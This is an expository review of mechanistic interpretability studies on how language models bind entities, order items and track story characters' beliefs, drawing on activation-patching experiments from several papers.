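Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that both members of a pair carry the same tag, which they call a binding ID. In their main task, a typical prompt puts Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters has to name the city where Alice or Bob lives. On their account, the states of "Alice" and "France" carry tag 0, those of "Bob" and "Thailand" carry tag 1, and the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country with Bob's tag.

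The researchers first tested this by swapping states between runs. Suppose that in the counterfactual prompt Carol lives in the capital of Japan and Dan in the capital of Egypt. They copied the first country's states, at every layer, into the original run and froze the states of the other tokens in the list. The model then placed Alice in Tokyo and still placed Bob in Bangkok. If the state of "Japan" contained a link to Carol herself, it would not have helped the model answer a question about Alice. When the researchers copied Carol's states too, the model placed Carol in Tokyo and had almost no preference among the cities for Alice. The tag therefore works independently of the person and country that carry it.

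Feng and Steinhardt then proposed that the tag is a vector added to the rest of the state. For person $e$ and country $a$ in pair $k$, the states would be

$$h_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad h_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where $f$ represents the person or country and $b$ is the tag. Subtracting the average state of first countries from the average state of second countries cancels the $f$ terms and leaves $b_A(1)-b_A(0)$. The researchers estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two tags. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

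| States shifted | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The measure compares only the two possible answers, so a score near zero means the model swapped them. Shifting both people and countries made the tags match again and restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

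The tags also transfer between tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the tags with differences measured separately. Accuracy was 88% with differences from the same task, 80% with differences from a task about people and the food they like, 71% with differences from a task about coloured shapes, and 31%, about the level of guessing, with random vectors. Mixtures of two pairs' tags also worked as tags if the two were far enough apart. This suggests that the tags form a continuous scale more than a set of separate labels.

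The result was different in a multiple-choice task where the options came before the question, which the researchers tested on a 13-billion-parameter model called Tulu. They copied only the states at the end of each option, where the text was identical in both runs, and this almost completely changed which letter went with which option. Those states must have contained the letter itself, or something equivalent, rather than just a shared tag.

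### Does the tag depend on where the words are?

If the model used token position to find Bob's country, swapping the countries' apparent positions should change the answer. RoPE makes this easy to test because it acts only inside attention. Feng and Steinhardt left each state unchanged and altered only the rotation of its key, so that later attention was computed as if the token were at a different position.

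Moving the two people past each other changed almost nothing, while moving the countries had a small, gradual effect. A country that appeared later became a more probable answer, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards recent tokens.

This test rules out token position as the main way the model finds the answer. It is weaker evidence about what the tag represents. The model had already computed the states with the words in their original order, so the tag could still mean "first" or "second". Pair 0 always came first in these prompts, so an arbitrary label would have behaved just like an ordinal position.

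### A direction for first, second and third

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for order within the tag. Their prompts had seven pairs in the form "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", followed by a question such as "Box Z contains the". They saved the state of the box's letter in the question (here, "Z") for 1,000 prompts and ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

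In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly in layer 8, one direction separated the states by ordinal position. States for boxes listed first lay at one end, states for boxes listed seventh lay at the other, and the rest lay in order between them. The letters made little difference. PCA did not use the ordinal positions, so unlike the gradient searches in GPT-2 small, it could not have picked the direction for its effect on the answer. Dai and colleagues call the information along this direction an ordering ID. They found similar directions in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

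To test whether the model uses the direction, they edited the state of the first box's letter in the question:

$$x^{*}_{0,l} = x_{0,l} + \alpha B_r^{\top}\left(B_r x_{0,l} + \beta v\right).$$

- $x_{0,l}$ is the original state at layer $l$, where the 0 stands for the first box, and $x^{*}_{0,l}$ is the edited state.
- $B_r$ projects the state onto the leading PCA directions for the relation $r$, such as "is in". $B_r^{\top}$ converts the result back into a full-sized vector.
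- $v$ is the size of one step along the order direction, 2.5 for Llama2-7B. The second PCA direction received a fixed value.
- $\beta$ is the number of steps, from 0 to 6.
- $\alpha$ scales the whole edit and was 3 for Llama2-7B.

This edit changes the state's own coordinate along the order direction, without copying anything from a counterfactual run. If the original coordinate is $c$, the new one is $c + \alpha(c + \beta v)$. With these settings, that equals $4c + 7.5\beta$, so the edit quadruples the original coordinate and adds 7.5 for every step.

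One step should make the model treat Box Z as the second box, two steps as the third, and so on. For one of the prompts, where the unedited answer is "coffee", the results were:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next item in the list | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The model gave "map" twice and skipped "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each ordinal position covers a range of values along the direction. Suppose the edited coordinate starts at 0 and moves in steps of 7.5, which matches the settings above. Suppose also, with invented ranges, that "map" covers 14 to 23, "coat" 23 to 29, and "string" 29 to 36. Two steps lead to 15 and three to 22.5, both in the range for "map". Four steps lead to 30, in the range for "string". When the ranges are unequal, equal steps will repeat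 some items and skip others.

Each item's logit, averaged over many prompts, peaked at roughly the expected number of steps. The effect also held in five other datasets, with sentences such as "The bug is sold by person Esta". In a second version, the researchers replaced the fixed steps with the average difference between the states of first boxes and later boxes. The results were similar, so the effect doesn't depend on the hand-picked step size.

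### Separating ordinal position from token position

In these lists, the third box also has a later token position than the second, so Dai and colleagues ran three controls to test whether the direction follows box order or token position.

The first control used repeated clauses. One prompt might say "the PC is in Box Z" twice and then introduce a second box. Another might say it once and then introduce a second box and a third. The second box in the first prompt and the third box in the other are then at the same token position, but they differ in ordinal position if repeated boxes count once. PCA on such prompts still showed a direction along which ordinal position increased, and the points were arranged much as before. This control also holds the number of clauses constant, so the direction seems to follow the number of different boxes. However, at a fixed token position, a lower ordinal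 position always comes with more repetition, and PCA could have picked up on that instead. This is less likely because the original arrangement was similar and involved no repetition. PCA also shows only how the states are arranged, not whether they affect the answer.

The second control put filler words such as "I will find out that" before the whole list. The coordinate along the order direction had almost no correlation with the filler's length but still correlated highly with ordinal position. This rules out absolute token position, but not distance from the start of the list, which still increases with ordinal position because the filler moves every box by the same amount. Wang and colleagues' longer openings for the John-and-Mary sentences had the same weakness.

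In the third and most convincing control, Dai and colleagues inserted a long run of interjections ("ah, ah, ...") between the first pair and the second, then repeated the edit. If one step meant "look a few tokens further on", it would now lead to an "ah". The model's answer still moved to the second item, much as it had without the interjections. The interjections lengthen only the first gap, though, so the later items remain evenly spaced.

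Together, the controls make a token-position account hard to defend, because it would need a different explanation for each one. It is less clear what the model counts. Dai and colleagues replaced the clauses with text that mentioned each object and box without saying that one was in the other, and the coordinates of objects and boxes remained strongly correlated. The direction therefore mainly encodes order of mention, whether or not the text states a relation.

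### The heads that find the object

Dai and colleagues studied a single token in the question and did not identify the components that use its ordering ID. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, had already traced a circuit for the same task in the first Llama-7B. Using path patching, they worked backwards from the answer and found 72 attention heads in four groups:

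1. Five structure readers act at the earlier mention of the queried box and attend mainly to tokens in its own clause.
2. Twenty position detectors act at the box's letter in the question and take up information from that earlier mention.
3. Seven position transmitters bring the result to the last token.
4. Forty value fetchers use it to attend to the right object and copy it to the output.

With all heads except these 72 set to their average output, the model answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the full model. Guessing would give 14%, and random sets of 72 heads scored zero. The circuit isn't complete, because heads outside it can do part of what the value fetchers do. Removing the value fetchers reduced accuracy to zero in the circuit, but to 19% in the full model.

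To find out what each group of heads passes on, Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs from a counterfactual run, whose prompt had different letters and objects and asked about a different box. As in the earlier example with the apple, the coat and the map, the model's answer shows whether the outputs carried an object or a position. The value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 position detectors and five of the seven transmitters carried the position. The role of the structure readers remained unclear, because none of the tests had much effect on them.

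The word order of the prompts helps explain why a model would use position here. In "the coffee is in Box Z", the object comes before the box, so the causal mask keeps the letter Z out of the state of "coffee". The value fetchers attend directly to "coffee", so the match must rely on something other than the letter. Position in the list would work, since the object and its box share it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found a subspace for such order information in the queries and keys of attention, where this match has to take place.

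The two studies also found the information in the same place. In layers 1 to 13, Prakash and colleagues' position detectors write to the token for the box's letter in the question, and Dai and colleagues edited that same token in layer 8 of the next version of Llama. Cui and colleagues describe this route as a common finding, with order information forming at the entity's tokens in the middle layers and then moving to the last token.

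Prakash and colleagues also tested what disturbs the position signal. They changed the counterfactual prompt, copied the position transmitters' outputs into a run on the unchanged original prompt, and counted how often the model gave the expected object.

| Change to the counterfactual prompt | Expected object |
|---|---|
| Filler text at the start | 35% |
| Filler text at the end | 34% |
| Extra words between object and box | 38% |
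| Extra clause, with another object and box, at the start | 25% |
| Three extra boxes, with no objects, before the queried clause | 20% |
| "Is not in" instead of "is in" | 18% |
| Box named before its object | 16% |

Filler text did little harm, as in Dai and colleagues' controls. The drop after an extra clause at the start may not count against ordinal position, because it depends on which answer the researchers expected. In their example, the queried object is fifth in the lengthened counterfactual list, yet they counted the fourth object of the original list as correct. A model that counts from the start of the list would output the fifth object and fail the test. The results for empty boxes and changed wording are harder to explain by a plain count of objects. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model numbers the associations between boxes and objects, and that the meaning of the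 association matters too.

Further training of Llama-7B improved this existing mechanism. The same heads accounted for most of the box-task accuracy in three models made this way. Two of them, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, had learned arithmetic and scored 82% on the box task, compared with 66% for Llama-7B. Using only the original 72 heads, they scored 73% and 72%. Copying the value fetchers' outputs from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, with both models given the same prompt, raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned level. Copying the position transmitters' outputs produced a smaller gain.

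### More than one fact about each item

A list of boxes needs only one index, but a text can contain several facts about the same thing. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used short stories with three entities and four relations. One story names the countries where a boot, a radio and a chair are each manufactured, designed, sold and banned. In layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the states of the country names formed a rough grid, with one direction for the entity (first, second or third) and another for the relation. When the researchers moved a country's state across this grid, the country's logit was highest in its own cell and fell as the state moved away. Shifting states along random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

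The second direction may not encode only order. The relations in the sample stories always come in the same order, so "second relation" and "designed in" always refer to the same relation. When the researchers shuffled the facts about the later entities, the relation index mostly stayed the same. They take this as evidence that the index records the order in which the relations were introduced, but the result would be the same if the index reflected the relation's meaning. Their results partly support this alternative, because relations with similar meanings had similar representations. The evidence for an ordering ID is stronger for entities than for relations.

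### What makes binding IDs emerge in training

All these models learned from huge collections of text, which makes it hard to say what led them to use binding IDs. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a minimal version of the task. Each five-token input contained two entity-attribute pairs and a query. For "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the right output is "tall". The real inputs used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a network could not succeed by memorising which tokens go together.

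They tested for binding IDs with a mean shift like Feng and Steinhardt's. They averaged the states at the query token over many prompts about the first pair and, separately, over many about the second, then used the difference between the averages to switch the query from one pair to the other. They counted a flip if the network then gave the other entity's attribute. They calculated the averages from half of the entities and tested on the other half, so a high flip rate means that the binding ID works for entities that weren't used to measure it.

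A transformer of the same size as GPT-2 small reached a flip rate of 100% when it was trained on varied data. Two changes to the data lowered this figure:

- **Fixed roles.** When every token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, the flip rate fell to 44%. A network choosing at random between the two attributes would flip about half the time, so this is little evidence of a binding ID.
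- **A tiny vocabulary.** With only five different tokens, the flip rate was 23%. With larger vocabularies it was at or near 100%.

Architecture made no such difference. A feed-forward network without attention also reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the training data causes binding mechanisms to emerge.

In a second task, the networks had to complete patterns such as ABA or ABB with new tokens. With a vocabulary of 100, a network could solve the task with a flip rate of only 5%, which suggests that it relied on token statistics. With ten patterns instead of two, the flip rate was 95%. With two patterns, it also rose sharply if training continued long after the network had mastered the task. Diversity may therefore affect how soon such a mechanism appears as much as whether it appears.

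However, the binding task cannot show whether the networks learned ordinal position, because the first pair always occupies the first two tokens and the second pair the next two. This matters most for the feed-forward network, which has separate weights for each input position and could use a tag for a fixed slot. A natural next test would be to add interjections like those of Dai and colleagues, which separate a pair's order from its token positions in pretrained models.

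## Who believes what in a two-character story

To answer questions about a list of boxes, a model must link each box to its content. Stories often require it to link more than two things. If Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, a question about what Carla thinks is in the cup involves a person, a container and a drink. What Carla thinks is in the bottle also depends on whether she saw Bob fill it.

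Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people believe. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how language models answer simple questions about what others believe. Nikhil Prakash was also the first author of the study that traced the box circuit in Llama-7B, and the new account combines that work with the ordering IDs that Dai and colleagues found.

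### The stories

Existing theory-of-mind tests were hard to use for patching, because changing one detail often makes the rest of the story senseless. In one example the researchers give, someone opens a gate and causes a flood. If the gate stays shut in the counterfactual, the flood has no cause. The researchers therefore wrote CausalToM, a set of stories in which they could change each element separately.

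Every story has two characters, two containers and two contents. In the running example, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the prompt's rules, characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and the right answer is otherwise "unknown". So Carla believes the cup contains coffee, and her belief about the bottle is "unknown". A second version adds sentences specifying whether each character can observe the other.

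The main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. It answered 95% of questions correctly in the first version and 92% in the second. Many smaller models failed, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 35% and 9%. Each patching experiment used 80 cases that the 70B model answered correctly, so the results provide little evidence about its mistakes.

In the first version, nobody ever holds a false belief, and when Carla has no belief about the cup, the answer is "unknown". The task is therefore close to the box task, with an added check on whether the person and the container belong together.

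### Address, payload and pointer

Prakash and colleagues explain the model's answers with a pattern they call a lookback. It works rather like a cloakroom, where an attendant pins a numbered ticket to a coat, gives the owner a ticket with the same number, and later uses the owner's ticket to find the coat.

In a lookback, the model copies the number, a piece of reference information such as "second character", to two places. One copy, the **address**, sits at an earlier token beside the **payload**, the information the model may need later. The other, the **pointer**, goes to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention copies the payload to the later token.

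In attention, the pointer shapes the later token's query, the address shapes the earlier token's key, and the earlier token's value carries the payload. The pointer and address can be different vectors, as long as they have a high dot product after the query and key matrices transform them.

This scheme suits a model that reads from left to right. The question comes after the story, so the model must process the story without information about whether the question will concern Bob or Carla, the bottle or the cup. It can store each drink with an address and select one when it processes the question.

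### From the question to "coffee"

The proposed mechanism has two lookbacks, one after the other. For the question of what Carla believes the cup contains, it works like this:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind. Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. "Coffee" comes after "Carla" and "cup", so its token can receive copies of their IDs. These copies form the address "second character, second container". Beside them is the drink's own ID, "second drink". The token "beer" holds the corresponding IDs for the first items.
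3. In the question, "Carla" and "cup" pick up their IDs from the story and pass them to the last token, where they form the pointer.
4. In the **binding lookback**, the pointer matches the address at "coffee". The payload is the ID "second drink", which moves to the last token.
5. In the **answer lookback**, "second drink" is the new pointer. It matches the drink ID at "coffee", which now serves as an address, and the payload is the word "coffee" itself.

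If the question is about Carla and the bottle, the pointer is "second character, first container", which matches neither drink. That fits the answer "unknown", but the published pseudocode has no branch for this case, so it is unclear how a failed match leads the model to produce that word.

### Patching each stage

Prakash and colleagues tested the account by patching one stage at a time. The original run always used the story above, with "coffee" as the correct answer. The counterfactual story put Carla and the cup first, and Bob and the bottle second. The question stayed the same. In three of the four tests below, the counterfactual story also had new drinks, with tea in Carla's cup and water in Bob's bottle.

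| Vectors replaced in the original run | Drinks in the counterfactual story | Predicted answer | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and containers in the story, with the drinks frozen | Tea, water | Beer | 20–34 |
| Both drinks | Coffee, beer | Beer | 33–38 |
| Last token, to move the pointer | Tea, water | Beer | 34–52 |
| Last token, to move the answer | Tea, water | Tea | After 56 |

After layer 56, copying the last token's vector into the original run changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. The original story doesn't mention tea, so the vector must have carried the word.

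Between layers 34 and 52, the same patch made the model answer "beer", which is correct in neither run. The counterfactual story doesn't mention beer, so the copied vector can't have supplied the word. It seems to have carried a position, "first drink", as with "coat" in the earlier box example. Tea is the first drink in the counterfactual story, and beer is the first in the original.

The result also rules out a vector that identifies the answer by specific words. Both questions are about Carla and the cup, so a vector that encoded "look for Carla's cup" would have left the answer as "coffee". A vector that pointed to the word "tea" would have had no target. Of these candidates, only a vector that encodes order predicts the answer "beer".

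The original story has just two drinks, so a patch that merely made the model choose between them at random might yield "beer" about half the time. But Prakash and colleagues report that the change to "beer" occurred consistently at every layer in the range, which random choice would not produce.

In the second test, the researchers looked for the addresses and payloads at the drinks. The counterfactual story had the same drinks, so they could copy the vector for "beer" onto "beer" and the vector for "coffee" onto "coffee". The words stayed in place, but the vector for "beer" now came from a story in which beer was the second drink. If that vector included the address "second character, second container", the model should answer "beer" when asked about Carla and the cup. The patch worked best in layers 33 to 38. It did not have this effect in earlier layers, where the vectors contained the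 words but not yet the order information.

The researchers don't explain why the patch's effect is strongest only up to layer 38. The patch also swaps the drink IDs that serve as addresses in the answer lookback, which the model carries out between layers 52 and 56. On the proposed account, the patch should therefore keep producing "beer" until about then. One possible reason for the earlier limit is that the final match depends partly on the position of the drink's token, not only on an ID stored in its vector.

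### Why the drinks had to be frozen

The remaining test in the table concerns the names and containers in the story, which are the source of the IDs. The researchers copied the vectors for all four words from the story in which "Carla" and "cup" came first and "Bob" and "bottle" came second.

On its own, this patch should not change the answer, even if the account is right. Carla's new ID would reach the question and change the pointer to "first character, first container". It would also reach the token "coffee" and change its address in the same way, so the pointer and address would still match and the model would still answer "coffee".

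An unchanged answer could therefore mean either that the model uses no order information from the names and containers, or that it does and both copies changed together. To separate these explanations, Prakash and colleagues froze the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" in every layer at their values from the unpatched original run. The address at "coffee" then remained "second, second", the one at "beer" remained "first, first", and only the pointer changed.

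With the drinks frozen, the answer became "beer" when the patch reached layers 20 to 34. Without freezing, the patch rarely produced "beer", as predicted. Prakash and colleagues explain in the preprint that the patch in this test covers all layers up to the one shown, not a single layer at a time.

Freezing leaves the names with one set of IDs and the drinks with addresses made from another, a combination that never occurs in normal text. Changing one copy without the other always creates such a mismatch. The mismatch also makes the result depend on the claim that the drink tokens hold the addresses, which the test on the drinks supports independently.

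Further patches separated the character's ID from the container's. In one, the original story was the one with tea and water, and the question was what Carla believes the bottle contains. The right answer is "unknown", because Bob filled the bottle. The researchers then replaced the vector for "Carla" in the question with one from a story in which she was the second character, and the answer changed to "water". The patch changed the pointer from "first character, second container", which matches no drink, to "second character, second container", which leads to Bob's drink. Again, the output was not the correct answer in either run, since the counterfactual answer was "coffee".

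### Finding a subspace with a learned mask

All these patches replaced full residual-stream vectors, which contain much besides order. To find out which part mattered, Prakash and colleagues repeated the main tests but patched only subspaces, which they chose by training a mask.

They first collected 500 vectors from the relevant token and layer and computed their singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions that together describe how the collected vectors differ. Each direction $i$ then got a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1. The researchers trained these values on 80 examples to minimise

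$$-\text{logit}(\text{predicted word}) + \lambda\sum_i m_i .$$

The first term rewards directions that make the patched model more likely to produce the predicted word. The second adds a penalty for every direction used, and $\lambda$ sets its size. After training, they rounded each value to 0 or 1 and patched only the directions with a 1. They used another 80 examples for validation.

The subspaces were small compared with the full vector of 8,192 numbers. Prakash and colleagues report at most 14 dimensions for the addresses and payloads at the drinks, and at most 9 and 30 for the two tests at the last token. The subspaces for the names and containers were larger, with up to 167 dimensions.

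A mask is less flexible than the gradient searches used on GPT-2 small. It can only keep or drop directions that the researchers computed beforehand without looking at the answers, whereas those searches can rotate a direction freely until the answer changes. A mask is therefore less likely to select the kind of misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in a feed-forward block, but the researchers still train it on the predicted word. The full-vector patches involve no search, so they provide the strongest evidence for the account.

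In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) study how models separate what a character believes from what is true. They repeat the warning about learned subspaces and add a check. After finding a subspace that seemed to select the character's belief, they removed it from an otherwise unmodified run of OLMo-2-7B. Correct answers about the belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. The same check on the ordering IDs would show whether the model needs those directions when it isn't being patched.

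### When one character watches the other

If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob, she should know what is in the bottle. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this case. The sentence about who can observe whom would create a visibility ID, with an address in that sentence and a pointer in the question.

Carla couldn't observe Bob in the original run, where the answer was "unknown", but she could in the counterfactual run. Patching the sentences about visibility in layers 10 to 23 made the model answer with the original run's drink. Patching the question and the tokens after it had this effect only after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both sets of tokens together did. The researchers conclude that the lookback takes place in these layers, where patching only one side leaves the pointer and address mismatched.

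The gap is better evidence than the success of the joint patch, which would probably work however the information travelled. Because of the causal mask, the visibility sentences can affect only their own tokens and later ones, and the joint patch replaces all of these.

The payload's content is also unclear. When the researchers blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, accuracy dropped and, in some cases, stayed low even after the layers in which the characters' IDs form. They suspect that the payload is the observed character's ID, which would let the model look up what Bob knows. With only two characters, though, it could equally be "the other character" or "Carla knows about both containers". Adding a third character whom Carla can't observe would help distinguish these possibilities.

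Steele and colleagues tested the role of visibility by changing the text. In their stories, two people paint the same cup in different colours, and a third person sees only one of the painters. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the model's answer about the observer's belief in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about visibility changed none of the answers. A stated belief therefore seems not to need a visibility lookback, although the model must still retrieve it somehow. These tests show that the answer depends on the sentence about who saw what, but they don't show where in the network this happens.

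### Other models and other stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated the patches on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, again with 80 cases each. Both models behaved as the account predicts, so the mechanism isn't specific to one model size or family. The researchers patched only full vectors in these models because they lacked computing power, so they did not test whether small subspaces carry the IDs there too. They chose all three models for doing well on the task, and a model that struggles with it may work differently.

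They also tested the main model on BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories, some involving false beliefs. In one pair, the original answer was "almond milk" and the counterfactual answer, from an unrelated story, was "thrilling plot". Copying the last token's vector at layers 33 to 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the other option in the original story. After layer 59, the same patch produced "thrilling plot". These ranges are close to those in CausalToM.

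The BigToM result is valuable because the two stories share so little. A vector from a story about a plot is unlikely to refer to oat milk, but it can contain "first". The wording also differs, so a fixed token position is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers couldn't run all their tests on BigToM, and they call the evidence preliminary. They also found that the subspace for the pointer at the last token differed considerably between the two sets of stories. The model seems to use the same kind of information in both sets without always storing it along the same directions. By contrast, Feng and Steinhardt found that their tags still worked fairly well when moved between tasks.

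### What two items cannot separate

With only two drinks, the second is also the last, and marking each drink as earlier or later would give the same results as counting. Two arbitrary labels would too, as with Feng and Steinhardt's pairs. Dai and colleagues' results with seven boxes are better evidence that the IDs form an ordered scale.

Prakash and colleagues also tested stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. A mark that only distinguishes earlier from later can't identify each of three drinks. All three models succeeded when the characters couldn't observe each other, and patches on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave results consistent with the same two lookbacks. None of the models solved the task reliably when the stories included sentences about visibility, so the visibility lookback remains untested in three-character stories.

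The stories also always pair the first character with the first container and the first drink, and likewise for the second. Bob, the bottle and beer are all first, so a vector that carries "first character, first container" and one that carries "first drink" both lead to "beer". The former would be the pointer for the binding lookback and the latter the pointer for the answer lookback, but patching the last token cannot distinguish them. A story could separate them by introducing Bob with the bottle and Carla with the cup, and then saying that coffee went into Carla's cup and beer into Bob's bottle. Carla would then be the second character but have the first drink.

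Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out another restriction, which is that the questions always ask for the last item in a group. In each sentence the drink follows the person and the container, so its token can collect both their IDs. If the question were who filled the cup, the model would have to retrieve "Carla", a token that comes before "cup" and so can't hold any information about it. They also found that order alone explains the answers well with two or three groups but becomes unreliable for the middle items of longer lists.

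## Lists of twenty pairs

Most of the evidence for ordering IDs comes from short lists, such as Dai and colleagues' seven boxes or the two or three drinks in Prakash and colleagues' stories. Longer lists are harder for the models. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, tested 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The number of pairs at which recall fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance ranged from 3 to at least 24, with a median of 3 for models built with pre-2023 training methods and 16 for newer ones.

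Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched models that were reading lists of up to twenty groups. They found that the models still use ordinal position to find an item in such lists, but combine it with two other methods.

### Three ways to find an item

Suppose a list says what several people love, and the question is what Ann loves. The last token could carry three kinds of information that would lead to the answer, "pie":

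- In the **positional mechanism**, it carries the ordinal position of Ann's pair, and later layers retrieve the food at that position.
- In the **lexical mechanism**, it carries the item named in the question, "Ann", and later layers retrieve the food bound to that name.
- In the **reflexive mechanism**, it carries a pointer to "pie" itself, and later layers follow the pointer back to that word in the list.

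The reflexive mechanism matters for questions such as "Who loves pie?" As with Carla and the cup, the answer comes first in its pair, so the state of "Ann" contains nothing about pie. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model stores a pointer to "Ann" in the state of "pie" while reading the list. It then copies this pointer to "pie" in the question and from there to the last token, where it uses the pointer to find "Ann".

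The following pair of prompts separates the three mechanisms:

| Place in list | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The original question is about Tim, so the right answer is "tea". The counterfactual question is about Ann, whose food in that prompt is pie. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the counterfactual run into the original run. If the vector carries "second pair", the model should answer "jam", the second food in the original list. If it carries "Ann", the model should answer "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer should remain "tea".

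### Position blurs in the middle

The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers tested all nine on two tasks, and tested Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B on ten. Most tasks had three items in each group, such as a musician, a style and an instrument. The patch always replaced the last token's vector at the last layer before the model retrieved the answer.

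With twenty groups, the positional mechanism accounted for nearly all answers when the patched position was at the beginning or end of the list, but only about 20% when it was in the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms explained many of the remaining answers, but some matched none of the three predictions. These unexplained answers clustered around the patched position, so the model still used approximate information about position. For example, if the copied vector came from a question about the tenth group, the model might name an item from the ninth or the twelfth.

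How much each of the other two mechanisms helped depended on the answer's position in its group. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first, the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last, and both contributed when it came in the middle. This pattern is expected under a causal mask, because only the last item in a group can hold information about all the others.

A list of twenty groups is also a longer text than a list of five, so length alone might have blurred the signal. To test this, the researchers padded shorter lists with filler to the length of the twenty-group list. The results stayed close to those for the same lists without padding, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens. Varying the wording from group to group, with twelve phrasings for each task, also made no real difference.

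Linear probes showed a similar pattern. They easily distinguished the first and last groups using the hidden states, but the states of the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list. This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that each ordinal position covers a range of values along one direction. If those values are bounded, each range must be narrower with twenty positions than with seven, so a small error is more likely to shift a value into a neighbouring range.

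The blur may also depend on the prompt. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar spread to nearby boxes in Gemma models after an object is removed from a box in the text. The spread was much weaker or absent when the prompt began with two worked examples.

### Why the models still answer correctly

A blurred position signal need not cause errors, because the mechanisms lead to different items only when an experimenter intervenes. In an unpatched run, "the tenth group", "Ann" and the pointer to "pie" all lead to the same item. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed prompts in which position and one of the other mechanisms indicated the same item, the model consistently gave that item. When they removed the item that the lexical or reflexive mechanism needed, the model relied on position, and its answers scattered around the right place.

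They also blocked attention between chosen tokens in Gemma 2 2B, which answered 98% of the box questions correctly without any blocking. For the question "Which box is the medicine in?", the lexical mechanism can directly use the word "medicine" in the question. Blocking that word from attending to any item in the list left accuracy at 90%. For the question "What is in Box Q?", the answer comes before the box, so the model must use the reflexive pointer stored at the earlier mention of Q. Blocking attention to that mention and the token after it, in layers 8 to 12 alone, reduced accuracy to 6%.

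The 90% figure also suggests that the lexical mechanism can often find the answer without much information about position. An ordering ID has to reach the question from the list, and the block should have cut off its most direct route, but the model still mostly succeeded. However, other tokens in the question could still attend to the list, so some information about order may have got through.

### A formula for the mixture

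Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the model's answer after a patch. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of the item in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

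The first term is a Gaussian, a bell curve centred on the patched position, so neighbouring groups also gain some score. The other two terms each add to the score of one group only and leave its neighbours alone. The width of the curve depends on the patched position through

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma,$$

where $n$ is the number of groups. The fitted curve is narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

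An example with invented numbers shows why the single peaks matter. Suppose the bell curve has a height of 2 at group 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Group 11 then scores 1.89, so from position alone, the odds of group 10 over group 11 are only $e^{0.11}$, or about 1.1 to 1. If the lexical mechanism adds 3 to group 10 and the reflexive mechanism adds 1, the odds rise to $e^{4.11}$, or about 61 to 1.

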